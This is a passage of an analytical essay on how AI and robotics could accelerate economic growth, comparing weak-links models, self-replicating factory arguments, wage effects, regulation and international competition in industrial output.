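| Share of spending that goes on goods | 0.4% | 2% |
| Robots' share of the work, in hours people would have needed | over 99.8% | over 99.8% |

Binder accepts that human services would become expensive compared with goods, but replies that this would not stop physical production from growing. That is correct, and the thousandfold rise in physical output is the better measure for some purposes, such as estimating how many drones or power stations a country can build. The fivefold or 25-fold rise is closer to how much better off its people would feel.

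The 20% share is only an illustration. If people spent half their money on things that only humans could provide, measured output could at most double unless workers moved into that work. If AI could provide most services acceptably, the limit would be much higher.

### Weak links

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a similar argument about production in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat the economy as a fixed set of essential tasks, each done by either people or machines. Output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. They call such tasks weak links, an idea that goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

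Suppose machines could perform some tasks in unlimited quantities and everything else stayed the same. GDP would rise by the factor

(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ^ (σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a share of 0.8 and an elasticity of 0.5, this gives the same limit of 5 as before. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. Unlimited software, which is about 2% of GDP, would then add less than 1% to GDP. Unlimited mental work of every kind, about a third of GDP, would add 19%.

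Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about a later article by Jones, also gives a gain of 19%, but for replacing half of all inputs. The formula produces this figure when the elasticity is 0.2.

A low elasticity fits the history of computing. The share of American business income that went to computers fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even as companies used far more computing power, because computing became so much cheaper.

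To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how automation affected it in the past. A company automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of them machines performed in each decade. For American private business, the estimated share was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

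They then combined these shares with official productivity figures. Machines appear to have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If companies had automated nothing new after 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

These findings depend heavily on the AI tool's judgement. If companies actually automated tasks half as fast as it estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The published instructions for car manufacturing also include "the fraction of farms that have automated the task" as a factor to consider, presumably left over from the agriculture instructions. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times.

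### What the weak-links model predicts

In the model, automation helps people find new ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. The March 2026 version of the paper has two main scenarios. In one, machines keep improving as they have across private business, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are then 13% higher than they would be at constant growth.

If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, for the same reason as in the acceleration formula, but the date indicates when growth becomes explosive in the model.

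The forecasts have changed with each revision. In January, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and found that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060, with growth eventually exploding in their central case. Ten weeks later, they used an elasticity of 0.3 and assumed machines would improve more slowly, and growth in the central case levelled off at 19% a year in the very long run. Jones's slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show growth reaching 13% in the fast scenario. A July blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), gives the date as 2040 and the elasticity as 0.2. The model therefore seems too sensitive to its inputs to show whether growth ever explodes.

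An earlier forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu was much lower, a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably affect in that time, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different values for the same inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year.

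Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes AI won't improve beyond its 2023 abilities. This is a strong objection, since by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. It undermines Acemoglu's list of tasks AI can do, but it doesn't show how much more the economy would gain if AI could do more of them.

### Where economists and Binder disagree

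*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to weak links. However, Jones and Tonetti's model gives explosive growth once machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti differ from Binder mainly about how long people will remain essential, and partly about what they are trying to forecast.

Jones and Tonetti list examples of work that people may do for decades: caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would hold back GDP in their model, but it would not hold back Binder's factories. Rewiring and negotiation are closer to what factory builders need.

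The model also fixes investment at 20% of GDP, close to today's level. Binder's growth rates assume that owners reinvest everything because robots earn such high returns. The two approaches would therefore predict very different growth even with identical assumptions about what machines can do.

Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is mostly right, since industry can build more of a scarce machine, though shortages of gearboxes or chip-making equipment could still cause delays. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people at every task that growth requires by about 2030, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The evidence is mainly that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on computers, which supports forecasts about wiring and repairs much less than forecasts about computer work.

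### Growth models in which machines make machines

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) assumes that computers keep getting cheaper and can eventually do most jobs. In the model, computers at first make workers more productive, and wages rise. Later they replace workers, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, and the economy grows at least ten times faster than before. This faster growth doesn't require a sudden change in the rate of invention, because cheap computers in effect enlarge the workforce.

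Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray made the requirement more precise in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2022). Their self-replication condition requires that machines be able to produce the robot services that replace workers, at a cost that stays limited however expensive human labour becomes. If this condition holds, growth can continue indefinitely while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If every new robot needed an hour of an irreplaceable specialist's time, the cost would rise with the specialist's pay and the condition would fail.

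Trammell and Korinek's equation for the growth of machines is the simplest case, and it depends on full automation and enough reinvestment.

In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), investors pay for computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Growth can become explosive because, in the model, enough computing power eventually automates every task. The model is therefore more informative about AI development than about how long industry would take to build robots for physical tasks.

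*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper about AI and research, describes another model in which growth can be explosive even when bottlenecks persist, if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

### If one task in 20 stayed human

Binder's estimate that production could grow 20-fold with one task in 20 left to people holds only if displaced workers can do that task and move to it. Jones and Tonetti's model shows how much this matters. In the table, people start out doing every task, and machines then become able to produce unlimited output in 95% of them.

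| Elasticity between tasks | Rise in output if displaced workers stay idle | Rise if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | none | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's 20-fold rise corresponds to the strictest case, in which each unit of output always needs the same amount of human work. Output could rise further if producers could use extra machines to save some of that work. But moving the workers makes a 20-fold difference to output at every elasticity.

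Moving workers into the remaining jobs in time would be difficult. If production doubled every year, the share of the workforce in those jobs would have to rise from 5% to 80% in four years. If the jobs took two years to learn, three people would have to be in training for every one at work. By the time production had grown fivefold, a little over two years after the start, everyone else would have to be in training. People would therefore need to start training while few workers were in these jobs.

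Some knowledge might take much longer to pass on. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, discusses what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks restarting the plants might take decades, because thousands of specialists know how to adjust particular machines and nobody has written all of that knowledge down. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is plausible for tasks that companies have already begun to automate, but less reassuring about a sudden expansion into work that nobody has recorded.

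The people who do the remaining work also have to be in the right place. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be in Chile for the other 1%. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough to support a largely automated economy of reasonable size, while Lee expects millions and perhaps hundreds of millions. Lee's range includes Binder's assumption of one in 20 of the world's workers, or about 180 million people. But those people would have to be spread over many sites, and someone waiting at a mine for a robot to get stuck can't also repair cables elsewhere.

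### Wages before and after workers run short

Robots limit what people can earn as long as displaced workers outnumber human-only jobs. Few employers would pay a person much more than a robot costs for the same work. Displaced workers would compete for the remaining jobs and push down pay there too, except where skills were scarce. Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost 8% of today's wage, so ordinary pay could fall a long way. Cheaper goods would offset some of the loss, but housing and land might not get cheaper.

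Once growth had absorbed all the spare workers, wages could rise faster than total output, because human work would be the only thing that industry could not produce more of. Suppose that wages for the last human task make up 5% of output at that point and that the elasticity is 0.5. If the output of machines then doubled, total output would rise to about 1.9 times its earlier level and wages to about 3.6 times theirs.

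In Jones and Tonetti's model, if 3% of tasks always need people, workers' share of income eventually approaches 100% and growth slows to around 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If machines learn every task instead, owners of capital receive all the income. Workers could therefore earn extremely high wages for a while and then lose them when machines learn the last task.

Something similar can happen within a single occupation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones reports that there are now more of them, with higher pay. Their job includes more than reading scans, so better software makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI could take over the whole job.

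Economists disagree less about how automation affects workers than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks*, find that moving a task from people to machines always reduces labour's share of income, and may reduce the demand for workers even when productivity rises. Jones and Tonetti's model includes that loss, but in it cheaper machine work also makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mookherjee and Ray show that wages could keep rising even while labour's share shrank towards zero, if the economy grew fast enough and displacement were gradual, but an industrial explosion would displace people much faster.

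High output would at least make it easier to compensate people who lost their jobs. Jones points out that rich countries already redistribute a lot of income and would have far more to share. Whether they would share it depends on politics, which growth models can't predict.

### From a working prototype to mass use

Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first prototype with all the physical abilities of a person and 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He bases this on the spread of slower machines that already work. Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour, seemed about to spread everywhere when he visited six years earlier. The company has grown a lot, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects the robots weren't reliable enough and needed too much human maintenance for a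 business with low margins.

Waymo's driverless taxis work, but Lee expects the company to need years to replace most human-driven taxis because it has to build factories and win approval from regulators. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since self-driving cars completed a race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005. Much of that time was spent making the software reliable, and AI of the kind Shulman assumes would shorten that work.

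Lee expects the number of robots to grow from 16,000 to a billion in 10 to 20 years. That takes 16 doublings, or one every 7.5 to 15 months, which is about the pace Davidson and Hadshar expect. Lee differs from them mainly about when the doublings will begin. He thinks human-level hands, balance and durability are still far off, and a robot that breaks down after a week may not repay the cost of repairing it.

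Cheap specialised machines could delay the adoption of humanoids further. Lee notes that a simple robot can often do 90% of a job if a person puts a box of parts beside it. Replacing that person with a humanoid saves one wage but adds an expensive machine to maintain. This trade-off slows humanoid sales more than it slows automation, since a cheaper robot arm on wheels might eventually move the box.

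Cotra thinks inadequate AI limits robots more than inadequate bodies do. If so, better software could quickly make existing machines useful. She gives a more than 50% chance that "self-sufficient AI", meaning machines and software that could keep growing in number without people, will arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra's estimate covers more than converted car factories, because it includes routes that bypass ordinary robots, such as tiny machines based on biology.

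Binder considers a few years of slow adoption almost irrelevant, because nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI to spread more like skilled workers arriving than like cars. An AI worker could start using existing software at once, but a robot also has to be built, installed and maintained. A delay at each new factory could also lengthen the doubling time, which a slow start would not.

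### Safety rules and planning permits

Permits are an example of a recurring delay. If production doubled every year and approval took three years, companies would need pending applications for seven times as many factories as they already ran, as with chip plants that take three years to build. Companies could apply that far ahead if they were confident about demand and the authorities could handle the applications. If an agency could approve only a fixed number of plants each year, growth would become linear, as in the lunar factory once imports reached their limit.

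According to Forethought's notes on its interview with Binder, roughly annual doubling is possible even with "heavy regulation". But Binder's most detailed construction times leave out permit delays. Factories could still grow quickly under strict design or pollution rules, but not at the estimated rate if each one had to wait for a slow approval that nobody had requested in advance.

Safety rules would probably matter most while people and robots worked together. Cotra and Lee discuss the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that a walking robot can fall and injure someone. Companies could avoid much of this risk by using wheeled machines or keeping people out of automated factories. Robots that build factories in towns, repair power lines or carry goods along public roads would still need permission to work around people.

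### Whether competition would defeat restraint

Binder thinks regulation will slow the process but probably won't stop it. If one American state bans the robots, factories can move to another. If China uses them and the United States refuses to, China gains a much larger industrial base. Even with an agreement, the two countries would have to stop everyone else from acquiring the technology, and the reward for breaking the agreement would grow every year.

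The argument is stronger for the long run than for the first few years. Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but at first it would need chips, magnets and precision machinery from a small number of suppliers, such as ASML and China's magnet makers. Governments that controlled these suppliers could slow everyone else if they agreed with each other. Their control would weaken as other countries learned to make the same equipment.

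Governments have also restricted profitable technologies for decades while other countries used them. Germany closed its nuclear power stations, and much of Europe has grown few genetically modified crops. These choices show that voters and governments sometimes accept an economic disadvantage. But staying out of an economy that doubled every year would cost far more, so they don't show that restraint would last.

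Vasco Grilo's comment on Forethought's interview, that Binder shows possibility but not likelihood, applies most strongly here. Input-output tables can show how quickly factories could multiply, but not whether a government will allow it, whether rivals will cooperate or how long the public will tolerate mass unemployment. Binder's claim that some country would eventually allow it is a political forecast, and he gives no probability for it.

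### Could one country outproduce the rest of the world?

A country that doubled its industrial output every year could overtake the rest of the world surprisingly soon. The table shows how soon if the country starts with a fifth of the world's output and the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. It also covers a country that starts with 1%, and the slower doubling that solar power might impose.

| Starting share of world output | Years to match all other countries, doubling every year | Years, doubling every two years |
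|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 14.5 |

These times begin when the country reaches its full growth rate. Binder expects the first doubling to take four to five years, so rivals would have some warning. If they began doubling at the same rate, the leader would keep its lead but not extend it. They might also cut off exports of minerals or machinery, which would hurt a small country more than a large one with its own mines and suppliers.

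The notes for Forethought's podcast with Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An economy growing 2.3% a year does take 30 years to double, but much of that growth comes from better technology. A country that doubled its GDP by copying its existing factories would have twice as many weapons, but they would be no more advanced. It would gain the 30-year lead only if its AI also did much more research than its rival's.

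GDP would be a poor guide to the military balance. In the example with goods and human services, a thousandfold rise in factory output raised GDP only fivefold. A country could therefore look moderately richer than its neighbours but be able to build hundreds of times as many drones. Binder adds that automated factories and weapons would need few workers or soldiers, so a country with a small population could become a major military power if it had enough raw materials and energy.

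Forethought's podcast also discusses whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage, and whether one of them could lose the race to develop advanced AI but win the race to build factories. Such governments can direct savings into industry and override local objections. They can also make very large planning mistakes, and a rival with better AI might design better factories. China's ability to build a factory in six to nine months is more concrete evidence of an advantage than its form of government is.

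Automation could also change politics within countries. Binder argues that governments have had to pay attention to citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. A government that drew its income from automated factories and its security from automated weapons would need its citizens less, much as some rulers with large oil revenues do today. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Countries without such institutions would have more reason to decide who owns the factories and who controls the weapons before machines replace most workers.
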